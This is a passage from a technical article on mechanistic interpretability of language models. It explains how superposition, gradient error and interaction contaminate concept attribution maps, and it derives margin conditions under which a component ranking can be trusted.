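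A classical result called the Welch bound, which Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) use in *Superposition Without Interference?*, limits how small the overlap can be. For $n$ directions of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $n > m$, it implies that

$$\text{mean squared cosine} \ge \frac{n - m}{m(n-1)}$$

where the mean covers all pairs of different directions. For 100 concepts in 20 dimensions, this gives 0.04, so a typical cosine is at least 0.2 in size.

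### One concept in another's reading

Take two concepts with directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1 and a cosine of 0.2. Suppose that the activation contains 3 units of concept 1 and 2 units of concept 2, so that $x = 3d_1 + 2d_2$. A component that reads concept 1 with a dot product gets

$$d_1 \cdot x = 3 + 2 \times 0.2 = 3.4$$

The extra 0.4 comes from concept 2. If an experimenter patches concept 2 to zero, the activation becomes $3d_1$ and the reading of concept 1 falls to 3.0, even though the amount of concept 1 has not changed. Any later component that reads along $d_1$ responds as if concept 1 had become weaker.

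This patch requires the experimenter to know the true amount of concept 2. The unit-vector patch from earlier uses a dot product, which gives 2.6 for concept 2 instead of 2. Setting that reading to zero subtracts $2.6d_2$ and lowers the reading of concept 1 to 2.88. This is below concept 1's true value, so the patch has also removed some of concept 1.

Contamination can make a map rank the wrong component first. Suppose the output depends only on the reading along $d_1$. Between the two prompts, component h1 changes concept 1 by 1 unit and component h2 changes concept 2 by 6 units. In the row for concept 1, h1 scores 1.0 and h2 scores 1.2, so the map assigns concept 1 to h2. Everything in this example is linear, so the error doesn't depend on the later-layer interactions described in the previous section.

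A prompt pair that differs only in concept 1 avoids the problem, because h2 then writes the same amount of concept 2 in both runs. Real pairs often change several concepts at once, and small overlaps can add up. If 40 other concepts each change by 1 unit and have a cosine of 0.02 with $d_1$, they shift the reading by 0.8 when all the signs agree. The shift is typically only about 0.13 when the signs are random, but a guarantee about the map has to allow for the worst case.

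### Effective interference

Cosines alone cannot show how much contamination to expect, since two overlapping concepts that never occur together do not disturb each other. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, therefore combine the cosine with how the concepts are used. Let $z_i$ be the amount of concept $i$ on a given input. The effective interference between concepts $i$ and $j$ is

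$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\,\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j] = \rho_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\,M_{ij}$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the cosine, $\pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of inputs on which both concepts are active, and $M_{ij}$ is the average of $z_i z_j$ on those inputs. Two invented pairs show how the three factors trade off:

| | Cosine | Frequency together | Joint magnitude | Effective interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
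| Pair A | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Pair B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 9 | 0.018 |

Pair A interferes more than five times as much as pair B, although its cosine is a quarter of the size.

The formula comes from the squared length of an activation, which Costa and Tolooshams call its energy. In the earlier example, the two concepts contribute $9 + 4 = 13$ separately, and the overlap adds a cross term of $2 \times 0.2 \times 3 \times 2 = 2.4$. A cross term is called constructive if it is positive and destructive if it is negative, but a constructive term can still make a map less accurate, as with the inflated reading of 3.4.

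Effective interference is an average over a dataset, but a concept attribution map usually comes from a few hand-picked prompts. On an input where both concepts are active, pair B has an average cross-contribution of $0.2 \times 9 = 1.8$, compared with $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$ for pair A. If every prompt in an experiment contains both concepts of pair B, that pair interferes more than pair A, even if its concepts rarely occur together in ordinary text. The frequencies used to calculate effective interference should therefore come from the prompts used to make the map.

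### How autoencoders handle overlap

Sparse autoencoders have the same problem when they extract features. If the encoder reads each feature along the direction in which the decoder writes it, then in the two-concept example it reads 3.4 and 2.6, and the autoencoder reconstructs $3.4d_1 + 2.6d_2$ instead of $3d_1 + 2d_2$. Costa and Tolooshams prove, for two active features and one small training step, that reducing this error pushes the two directions towards a right angle. This happens only on inputs where both features are active, so features that never occur together can keep overlapping.

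They tested this prediction on four kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on the layer 8 residual stream of Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 features, about 40 of them active at a time. During training, the squared overlap across all features rose, while the squared effective interference fell from its peak. A researcher who tracked only cosines would have concluded that interference was getting worse.

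Most practical autoencoders have more freedom than this, and they can correct a reading without changing the angle between features. The example allows three corrections:

- A bias can subtract 0.4 from the reading of concept 1. This is right on average, but if concept 2 is absent, the corrected reading is 2.6 instead of 3.
- A smaller gain can multiply the reading by $3/3.4 \approx 0.88$, which also depends on the usual amount of concept 2.
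- A separate encoder direction, $w_1 = (d_1 - 0.2d_2)/0.96$, gives exactly 3 whatever the amount of concept 2, because $w_1 \cdot d_2 = 0$.

The autoencoders learned biases and gains close to the values the theory predicts, especially for two of the four kinds. With separate encoder directions, features that were often active together tended to have positive cosines, yet the encoder's reading of one feature responded little to the other. The absolute values of the cross terms added up to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's energy, but their net sum was only about 15–25% because terms of opposite sign cancel.

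This matters for any map whose columns are autoencoder features. Even if the encoder measures a feature correctly, a patch writes along the decoder direction, where the overlap remains. Later components of the language model read the result with their own weights, without the encoder's correction. The energy figures cannot show whether those components pick up the overlap, and Costa and Tolooshams make no claim about causal relevance. Their measure is better suited to choosing pairs of features for a patching experiment.

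### Interference weights

Overlap also creates connections between concepts that have nothing to do with each other. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits series. Their network compresses a list of features $z$ into fewer dimensions with a matrix $W$ and then tries to recover it:

$$\hat z = \text{ReLU}(Uz + b), \qquad U = W^\top W$$

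ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. $U_{ij}$ is the effective weight from feature $j$ to feature $i$. With 100 features, $U$ has 10,000 entries, but the task needs only the 100 on the diagonal, which connect each feature to itself. Because the network has just 20 dimensions, the feature directions overlap, and many of the other 9,900 entries must be nonzero values, called interference weights.

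Interference weights are especially difficult for patching because they are real connections. If feature $j$ has an interference weight to feature $i$, patching $j$ can change $i$, and exact patching measures that change correctly. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the network learned to use $j$ for $i$. Removing the approximation error of a gradient estimate would not prevent this mistake.

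Olah and colleagues compare two ways of separating interference weights from real ones. One subtracts the ideal weights, those the network would have without superposition, and treats what remains as interference. The other removes one weight at a time and checks whether the loss, the network's error on the task, rises. In their comparisons, they counted a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the real weights were large and positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

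The simpler method of dropping all small weights fails in more realistic cases. A second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, had to combine features instead of just returning them, and some of its real weights were no larger than some interference weights. Olah and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in a small language model, in a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text.

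The exact tests require too much computation for large models, because the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and the second test requires removing each one separately. Olah and colleagues tried substitutes that need less computation, such as a weight's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. The substitutes looked more promising when judged by how much useful weight they kept than by how many real weights they found, since missing an unimportant weight does little harm. They ask readers to treat all these results with low confidence, like preliminary experiments a colleague presents at a lab meeting.

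### Training features to be almost orthogonal

Another approach is to reduce the overlap itself. Miller and colleagues add a penalty to the training of a sparse autoencoder, so that it minimises

$$\frac{\lVert \hat x - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert} + \lambda \sum_{j<k} (d_j \cdot d_k)^2$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalises every overlap between two features, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. The penalty applies to all pairs of features, including those that never occur together, unlike the training pressure that Costa and Tolooshams describe.

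The reason for penalising squared cosines is a bound on spill-over. Miller and colleagues assume an ideal output that depends on the true amount of each concept, and compare it with the output of a model that reads each concept by a dot product. When an experimenter changes concept $j$ by $\delta$, the bound on the squared difference between the two grows with

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} (d_j \cdot d_k)^2$$

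In the earlier example, removing 2 units of concept 2 gives $4 \times 0.04 = 0.16$, which is the square of the 0.4 change in the reading of concept 1. The bound has a second term for the overlap present before the intervention.

They tested the penalty on Gemma 2 2B, a language model with 26 layers. They first fine-tuned an existing autoencoder with 65,536 features, of which 20 are active at a time. They then froze its decoder, inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 so that all information had to pass through it, and fine-tuned the language model around it. Both stages used a dataset of mathematical problems. Computing the penalty for every pair of features would have been too slow, so each training step used a random sample of 1,024 features.

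To test the result, the researchers found 12 features for male first names and swapped them in 30 word problems, for a total of 3,960 combinations. A successful patch changes the name without affecting the reasoning. With the strongest penalty, the model used the intended new name 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Accuracy on math problems did not change significantly. In one case, they replaced "Mike" with a feature for aquariums, and the model called the man Aquaman and still solved the problem correctly.

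Two other measures are less encouraging. The first is the share of the original answer's words that remain, in the same order, after the patch. The second is the divergence between the features active in the original and patched answers, which should be low if the patch is well isolated.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Original words kept | Feature divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
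| $10^{-5}$ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strongest penalty gives the best result on both measures, but by small margins, and the two weaker penalties do worse than no penalty. Miller and colleagues draw no firm conclusion from the middle rows. Isolation evidently does not improve steadily as overlap falls.

The test is also lenient on reasoning. As the researchers point out, the name in a word problem does not affect the answer, so many imprecise patches would leave the arithmetic intact. A stricter test would change one quantity in the problem and check that everything unrelated to it stays the same.

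Even a perfect optimiser could not remove all the spill-over, because 65,536 directions cannot all be perpendicular in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. The Welch bound implies that the squared cosines between one feature and all the others sum to at least 27 on average. The method also requires two rounds of fine-tuning for a single layer, and the second round changes the language model. A map made afterwards describes the modified model, so it is not direct evidence of where the original model carried a concept. The approach is more useful for a developer who wants a model that is easy to patch than for a researcher studying an existing model.

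### The dispute over neurons

How much effort to spend on overlap depends on how common it is, and researchers disagreed sharply about this in late 2026. Much of the argument concerns polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity differs from superposition, although many researchers took polysemantic neurons as evidence of superposition. For example, a network could represent concepts along perpendicular directions that do not line up with individual neurons. Each neuron would then help represent several concepts even though no two concepts overlapped.

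Researchers had been gaining confidence in neurons for some time. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give explanations as sparse as those from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement.

In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went further, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate poles. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He thinks much apparent polysemanticity is a neuron's original job expanding into neighbouring ones. For example, one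 neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". He acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing.

In November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote short descriptions of individual neurons. Using a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it. Tigges and colleagues still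 found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

These results concern strong activations and average performance. A map measures the effect on one concept, and that effect could change a lot while the average loss barely changes. Two closely matched prompts may also differ mainly in a neuron's weaker activations, where the descriptions are less precise.

A neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. In *Part 1*, an Anthropic Fellows study, they examined what that contribution means instead of what makes the neuron fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about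 who wrote the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases.

A map's results depend on how the researcher names the rows. If the rows are "password tools" and "Gospel authors", this neuron may score high in both, and both scores would be correct. If the row is "the answer is John", the same neuron is a clean example of that concept. The study's readout, the J-lens, also adds some noise. It averages gradients over many text positions, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) note in *Circuits Updates* that some of those positions corrupt the average.

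*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire, questions how far the sparsity result extends. The group measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, using the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, part of the apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens between experts. The group has not yet checked for this effect in the model that Goodfire tested.

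None of these studies measures the overlap between different neurons' contributions, which contaminates a reading along a concept direction. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.

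Simple counting supports her view of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons that all write into the same 768 dimensions, so by the Welch bound a typical cosine between two neurons' output vectors is at least 0.036. Sparsity offers limited protection, because the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token far outnumber the 5,376 dimensions of its residual stream. Even if each of those neurons represented only one concept, a component reading one concept from the stream could still pick up contributions from neurons that represent others.

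## How large a margin guarantees a clean attribution?

Gradient error, interaction and overlap all push a component's score away from the effect the researcher wants to measure. The attribution is still clean if the margin is large enough compared with these errors.

### The margin inequality

Let $T(c)$ be the target effect of component $c$, the quantity that the researcher wants to rank, and let $S(c)$ be its measured score. Suppose that no score differs from its target by more than $e$:

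$$S(c) = T(c) + \varepsilon_c, \qquad |\varepsilon_c| \le e$$

For two components $a$ and $b$, subtraction gives

$$T(a) - T(b) = S(a) - S(b) - (\varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b) \ge S(a) - S(b) - 2e$$

If the measured gap is above $2e$, the right-hand side is positive, so $a$ also has the larger target effect. Exchanging $S$ and $T$ in the argument shows that if the target gap is above $2e$, $a$ will score above $b$ whatever the errors are.

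The three-component network from the first section has known target effects, so the prediction applies to it. With $e = 0.6$, a gap must exceed 1.2 to guarantee a clean attribution. Concept A's gap of 1.7 is large enough, since h1 can fall no lower than 1.4 and h2 can rise no higher than 0.9. Concept B's gap is only 1.1, so its scores can become 0.9 for h2 and 1.0 for h3, which puts the wrong component first.

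Certifying the order is harder for a researcher with a real network, who sees only the measured scores. In the worst case for concept A, the measured gap is $1.4 - 0.9 = 0.5$. The order is right, but the researcher cannot prove it because 0.5 is below $2e = 1.2$. The target gap must exceed $4e$, here 2.4, to guarantee a measured gap above $2e$.

If we know only the error bound $e$, the threshold can't be lower than $2e$, because errors of size $e$ in opposite directions can close any smaller gap. More information about the errors can lower it. If each component has its own bound, the threshold for a pair is $e_a + e_b$. If all the errors lie between a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$, the threshold is $u - l$, because any error that all components share cancels in the subtraction. For errors between 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the threshold is only 0.3. This case is realistic for gradient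 estimates, whose errors often have the same sign on a given prompt.

### Several carriers and a whole map

Many concepts have more than one carrier. Let $C$ be the set of components that carry a concept. The margin of the row is then the gap between the weakest carrier and the strongest other component:

$$\min_{c \in C} S(c) - \max_{b \notin C} S(b)$$

If this margin is above $2e$, every carrier has a larger target effect than every non-carrier. The proof applies the inequality to the closest carrier and non-carrier, since all other such pairs are at least as far apart. The order among the carriers can still be wrong. With $e = 0.6$ and measured scores of 2.0, 1.9, 0.4 and 0.3, the gap of 1.5 between the second and third scores is above $2e = 1.2$, so the top two have larger target effects than the other two, but either of them could have the largest effect.

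Researchers seldom know in advance how many carriers a concept has, but they can look for a gap larger than $2e$ anywhere in the ranking. Every component above such a gap truly outranks every component below it. Researchers still have to decide how large an effect must be for a component to count as a carrier.

A complete ranking usually can't be guaranteed. The noising scores of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on IOI run from 1.21 down to −1.25, a range of 2.46 with 143 gaps between adjacent scores. At least one gap must be 0.017 or smaller, so $e$ would have to be below 0.009 to guarantee the order.

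A whole map is clean if every row meets its own condition, and a row that fails does not affect the others. Each row needs its own value of $e$, especially after normalisation, which divides the error by the difference between the two prompts' outputs. An error of 0.2 becomes about 0.03 when that difference is 7, but 0.4 when it is 0.5. If the error bounds hold only with some probability, the chance that at least one row fails is at most the sum of the rows' individual chances. With a 1% chance of failure in each of 20 rows, the guarantee holds for the whole map with a probability of at least 80%.

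### Published margin theorems

The closest published result is in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026). They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and compared prompts with 150 Bs to prompts with 50. The output was the logit difference between two answer words, neither of which was correct.

Their theorem concerns a head's direct attribution, which is simpler than a patching score. It is the dot product of the vector that the head writes at the last position with the difference between the two words' output directions. A head's score is the average change in this number between low-count and high-count prompts. The theorem makes two assumptions:

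- The $n$ matched pairs of prompts are independent of one another.
- For every head, the deviation of the paired difference from its true average is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\nu$, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\nu$.

Then, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the measured averages of all $M$ heads are within

$$\eta = \nu \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(2M/\delta)}{n}}$$

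of their true values. If the true scores at ranks $m$ and $m+1$, in absolute value, differ by more than $2\eta$, the measured top $m$ heads are exactly the true top $m$.

For a single head, averaging over $n$ independent pairs divides the variance parameter $\nu^2$ by $n$. By the Chernoff bound, a standard limit on the probability of large deviations, the error therefore exceeds $u$ with probability at most $2e^{-nu^2/2\nu^2}$. Multiplying this by $M$ bounds the probability that any head's error exceeds $u$, even if the heads' scores depend on each other. Setting the result equal to $\delta$ and solving for $u$ gives $\eta$. Taking absolute values cannot increase an error, so the margin inequality completes the proof.

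With Pythia-410M's 384 heads, 100 pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, $\eta$ is $0.44\nu$, so the gap must exceed $0.88\nu$. Using four times as many pairs halves the required gap. The same reasoning applies to average patching scores that meet the assumptions. In GPT-2 small, the two highest average noising scores on IOI differ by 0.13. If that were the true gap and $\nu$ were 1, a guarantee at the same $\delta$ would require about 4,100 prompt pairs, but the averages were computed from 1,000.

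The theorem covers only the error from using a limited number of prompts. In three of the four symbol orderings that Li and colleagues tested, each count allows only one prompt, so repeating that prompt provides no information about other prompts.

A second theorem in the same paper connects attribution to intervention. If the real effects of ablating and patching a set of heads differ from the heads' summed attributions by at most $\epsilon$, then substituting into the definitions shows that the ablation effect and the patching effects in both directions lie within $\epsilon$ of that sum. For single heads, combining this result with the margin inequality means that a gap above $2(\eta + \epsilon)$ between two heads' measured attributions also fixes the order of their patching effects. However, the experiments do not show that $\epsilon$ is small for all heads, and Li and colleagues point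 out that a high correlation between attributions and intervention effects would not show this either.

Two related theorems concern rankings of input features and of attended tokens. *MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's input features by the information that each adds beyond its correlated neighbours. Two features can swap places in the measured ranking only if their true scores differ by at most twice the error bound. Because the score is a ratio, the theorem also requires a denominator that stays away from zero. Normalised patching scores also have a denominator near zero, and so become unreliable, when the two prompts give nearly equal outputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses margins between attention scores to certify that a head attends most to the same tokens throughout a neighbourhood of inputs.

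### Error bounds from curvature and interaction

To use the inequality for patching, a researcher needs a value for $e$. For gradient estimates, one comes from a theorem by Asiaee (2026), in *Specialist Mediators*, which studies how fine-tuning changes a model. The experiments there patch activations from the fine-tuned model into the original model, with the same prompt in both. If the output is twice continuously differentiable along the path of the patch, the effect of patching a set of components together equals a sum of gradient terms plus a remainder of at most

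$$\tfrac12 \max \lVert H \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

where $\Delta$ contains the changes in all the patched activations and $H$ is the Hessian with respect to them. With a single component, this limits the error of attribution patching.

In the attention example from the section on gradient estimates, where $Y = 8\sigma(a) - 4$ and $a$ falls from 6 to 0, the second derivative never exceeds 0.77 in magnitude. The bound is therefore $\tfrac12 \times 0.77 \times 36 = 13.9$, while the actual error is 3.86. The bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because the output can never change by more than 8.

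The gradient terms for a set differ from the components' individual scores. Asiaee shows that two steps in a chain can each score the full effect, as the two inputs of an AND gate do under noising, so adding their scores counts the effect twice. A margin between individual scores can therefore identify the highest-scoring components without predicting their combined effect.

For exact patches, $e$ can come from interaction. Suppose that the target is the denoising score but the researcher has measured only noising scores. The two differ by the interaction term, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues bound this term by the product of two displacements and the curvature. Let $B_a$ and $B_b$ be the bounds for components $a$ and $b$. Since $N(c) = D(c) + I(c)$,

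$$N(a) - N(b) > B_a + B_b \quad \Longrightarrow \quad D(a) > D(b)$$

so the noising order matches the denoising order whenever the noising gap exceeds the sum of the two bounds. The condition also works in reverse, from denoising to noising.

The average scores in GPT-2 small show how strict this condition is, even with the measured sizes of the interaction terms in place of the looser curvature bounds:

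| Heads, higher noising score first | Noising gap | Sum of interaction sizes | Order guaranteed | Denoising gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 and 10.7 | 2.46 | 1.61 | Yes | 1.59 |
| 8.6 and 9.9 | 0.92 | 3.52 | No | −2.60 |
| 9.9 and 9.6 | 0.76 | 3.84 | No | 1.49 |

The first pair meets the condition and keeps its order. The other two pairs fail it by similar amounts, but only heads 8.6 and 9.9 switch order. Heads 9.9 and 9.6 keep theirs because their interaction terms are both negative and largely cancel when subtracted.

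Closer prompts make the condition easier to meet. If both displacements shrink by a factor of ten, the interaction bound shrinks by a factor of at least about a hundred, while the gap between two scores with different gradient terms shrinks by a factor of only about ten. A gap that was too small relative to the bound can then become large enough. The drawback is that a closer counterfactual can hide heads that contribute mainly through interaction, as it did in the earlier IOI example.

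In some networks the interaction is exactly zero, so any positive gap is enough. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers that Tracr had compiled from written programs. In 99 of them, no interaction term exceeded 0.00001 in size. Tracr stores each variable in its own perpendicular set of directions, and most operations use a variable without combining it with anything else that changes between the prompts.

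### How many concepts can overlap safely

Overlap needs a different calculation, because its error grows with the number of concepts. Suppose that $k$ concepts are active, each with strength 1, and that the cosine between any two concept directions is at most $m$ in absolute value. A component reads each concept by a dot product. In the worst case, the other $k-1$ active concepts all lower the reading of a concept that is present, while all $k$ raise the reading of one that is absent:

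$$\text{present} \ge 1 - (k-1)m, \qquad \text{absent} \le km$$

Every present concept reads higher than every absent one if $1 - (k-1)m > km$, which rearranges to

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right)$$

This is the margin inequality with separate error bounds. The true gap is 1, and the two errors add up to $(2k-1)m$. For $m = 0.1$, $k$ must be below 5.5, so five concepts are safe:

| Active concepts | Lowest present reading | Highest absent reading |
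|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The calculation for present and absent concepts also applies to the entries of an attribution map. In the row for concept 1, suppose that the output depends linearly on the reading along that concept's direction. A component's score is then its change in concept 1 plus an error of at most $m$ times its total change in all other concepts. In the example from the section on overlap, h1 changes concept 1 by 1 unit and h2 changes concept 2 by 6 units. With a cosine of 0.2, the error for h2 can reach 1.2, which exceeds the true gap of 1, and h2 does score higher. With a cosine of 0.1, the error is at most 0.6, so h1 still scores higher. If the carrier and its rival each change $k$ concepts by one unit, the condition is again $(2k-1)m < 1$.

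The same threshold appears in a classical result in sparse recovery, which is the reconstruction of a signal from a mixture of a few known directions. In that field, the largest absolute cosine is called the mutual coherence. According to a theorem by Elad, which *Multiple Suboptimal Solutions for Prediction Rules in Gene Expression Data* applies to genes, any solution with fewer than $(1 + 1/m)/2$ active directions is the sparsest possible. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* (2015) gives the equivalent condition $(2k-1)m < 1$. Under this condition, two standard algorithms, basis pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit, recover every combination of $k$ directions, whatever their strengths.

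Reading by dot products is a weaker method, which sparse recovery calls thresholding, and it has trouble with unequal strengths. In *Random Sampling of Sparse Trigonometric Polynomials II*, the proof for thresholding uses the $2e$ argument directly: the method succeeds if the contamination of every reading stays below half the smallest active strength. *Learning Simple Thresholded Features with Sparse Support Recovery* (2018) gives the condition

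$$km \le \frac{z_{\min}}{2 z_{\max}}$$

for strengths between $z_{\min}$ and $z_{\max}$. This can be stricter than necessary. Repeating the worst-case calculation with unequal strengths shows that it is enough for the total strength, divided by the weakest strength, to be below $(1 + 1/m)/2$. Two concepts with strengths of 4 and 1 and $m = 0.1$ have a ratio of 5, which is below 5.5. The weaker one reads at least 0.6 and an absent concept at most 0.5. The published condition would require $km$, which is 0.2, to be at most 0.125.

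The Welch bound, which *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* states as a lower limit on the mutual coherence, restricts how small $m$ can be. For many more directions than dimensions, this limit is close to $1/\sqrt{d}$ in $d$ dimensions, so the number of safe concepts grows only with $\sqrt{d}$:

- In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, up to 24 features of equal strength could be active, which is just enough for the 20 that Miller and colleagues' autoencoder uses at a time.
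- In the largest Gemma 3 model, the limit is 37 equally strong neurons, far below the 286,000 or so that it needs for a single token.

These figures assume the best geometry and the worst combination of signs. *Identification of Matrices having a Sparse Representation* weakens the second assumption by treating the signs of the strengths as random. With 10,000 directions and $m = 0.01$, the worst-case condition allows 50 active directions, but if the signs are random, basis pursuit recovers 86 with a probability of at least 99%. In an attribution map, concepts that do not change between the two prompts do not count towards $k$.

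The square-root growth is mostly a property of linear reading. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that if each concept must be readable by a linear function, the number of dimensions must grow almost quadratically with the number of active concepts. Adding a bias and a nonlinear activation to the reading barely changes this requirement, whereas general sparse recovery methods need only linear growth. The paper also shows that the important overlap is between the direction that writes one concept and the directions that read the others. A researcher who calculates $m$ from the writing directions alone may therefore overestimate or underestimate the contamination.

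### The additivity of concept attributions

A 2026 theorem uses curvature to bound a different error, the failure of separate concept scores to add up to the prediction. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, consider an encoder that turns a network's internal state into concept representations $v_1, \dots, v_k$ and a decoder that rebuilds the state from them. Let $g(v)$ be the output that the rest of the network computes from the rebuilt state. They study three ways to score concept $i$:

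- Insertion starts with all concepts at zero and measures the change in output when concept $i$ is added.
- Occlusion starts with all concepts present and measures the drop in output when concept $i$ is set to zero.
- Gradient-times-input multiplies the concept's representation by the gradient of the output.

Insertion resembles denoising and occlusion resembles noising, with zeros in place of a counterfactual prompt. The additivity error is the root-mean-square difference between $g(v)$ and the output for all zeros plus the sum of the scores. If the gradient of $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then for all three methods

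$$\text{additivity error} \le L \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v \rVert^4}$$

The theorem assumes that the average under the root is finite. It also assumes that the limit $L$ holds in a region containing the straight paths between the full representation, the zero representation and the representations with one concept added or removed.

The proof compares $g$ with a linear approximation plus a constant. By Taylor's theorem, the approximation error is at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert v \rVert^2$ for the full output and at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert v_i \rVert^2$ for the score of concept $i$. The score errors sum to at most $\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert v \rVert^2$ over all concepts. Adding this sum to the full-output error and averaging over inputs gives the bound.

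For the AND gate $g = v_1 v_2$ with both inputs at 1, insertion and occlusion give the same scores as denoising and noising, so each method's sum is off by 1, and the bound is 2. If $g$ is linear plus a constant, all three methods agree and the additivity error is zero.

Additivity alone does not protect a ranking, since an error of +1 in one score and −1 in another leaves the sum unchanged. The step for individual concepts in the proof is more useful. It implies that occlusion puts concept $i$ above concept $j$ whenever the gap between their gradient-times-input scores exceeds

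$$\tfrac{L}{2}\left(\lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \lVert v_j \rVert^2\right)$$

This ranks concepts within a prediction, whereas a row of a concept attribution map ranks components for one concept.

Kůr and colleagues tested the theorem on ResNet-50, an image classifier. Four kinds of autoencoder with linear decoders were additive up to rounding error. With a nonlinear decoder, the additivity errors ranged from 0.06 to 4.46. The complete bound, which also includes the error from rebuilding the internal state, ranged from 1,726 to 2,749. They estimated $L$ by sampling, and the bound varied by up to 40% between runs. Sampling can miss the point of greatest curvature, so the bound is not a strict guarantee, even though it is hundreds of times too large.

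### Choosing the target

The margin inequality is defined only after the researcher chooses a target effect. If the target is the noising score on one prompt pair, exact patching measures it without error, and any positive gap determines the order. That order might not hold for other prompts or for denoising. If the target is the average denoising score over all prompts of a certain kind, a noising experiment estimates it with both interaction and sampling error. Both targets are valid, but they can rank components differently, as they do for heads 8.6 and 9.9 on IOI.

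Errors from separate sources add up, by the triangle inequality. In the three-component example, $e = 0.6$ could consist of 0.1 from a gradient estimate, 0.3 from interaction and 0.2 from overlap. A researcher who wants to know whether h2 carries concept B would do best to reduce the interaction error, because removing it lowers the threshold from 1.2 to 0.6, well below the gap of 1.1.

Interaction is also the easiest part to remove, because a researcher can measure it directly with four forward passes. Measuring it for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 290 runs per prompt pair, since the heads share the two unpatched runs. After that, a curvature bound adds nothing to the comparison of noising and denoising on those prompts. The bound is still useful when there is only enough compute to patch in one direction, or when a researcher wants to know which prompts would produce little interaction.

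Questions about decisions need a different margin from questions about rankings. In the additive model that Khemais studies, patching a component changes the decision on an input exactly when the patch moves the score past zero. If the input's score is −1 and the measured effect of the patch is 3, the decision is certain to change if the error is below 2. The threshold contains $e$ once instead of twice because the comparison involves only one uncertain quantity. A component can rank first in its row and still be too weak to change any decision.

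### When the condition fails

All the conditions in this section are sufficient, but most are not necessary. A gap below the threshold means only that some combination of errors could reverse the order. Real errors may be much smaller than their bounds, or may cancel, as they do for heads 9.9 and 9.6. In Khemais's experiments, a similar tolerance condition certified far fewer cases than showed the predicted effect. Researchers should treat an uncertified row as unresolved and either look for a tighter error bound or remeasure the leading components with more prompts.

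If 20 components each contribute 0.1 to an effect of 2.0, every target gap is zero, and even a perfect experiment cannot rank them. How widely an effect is spread across components can vary within a single network. In Li and colleagues' symbol-counting task, setting one head's output to zero removed 90.6% of the effect of the count when all the Bs came before the Cs, but setting 12 heads to zero removed only 65.5% when the Cs came first.

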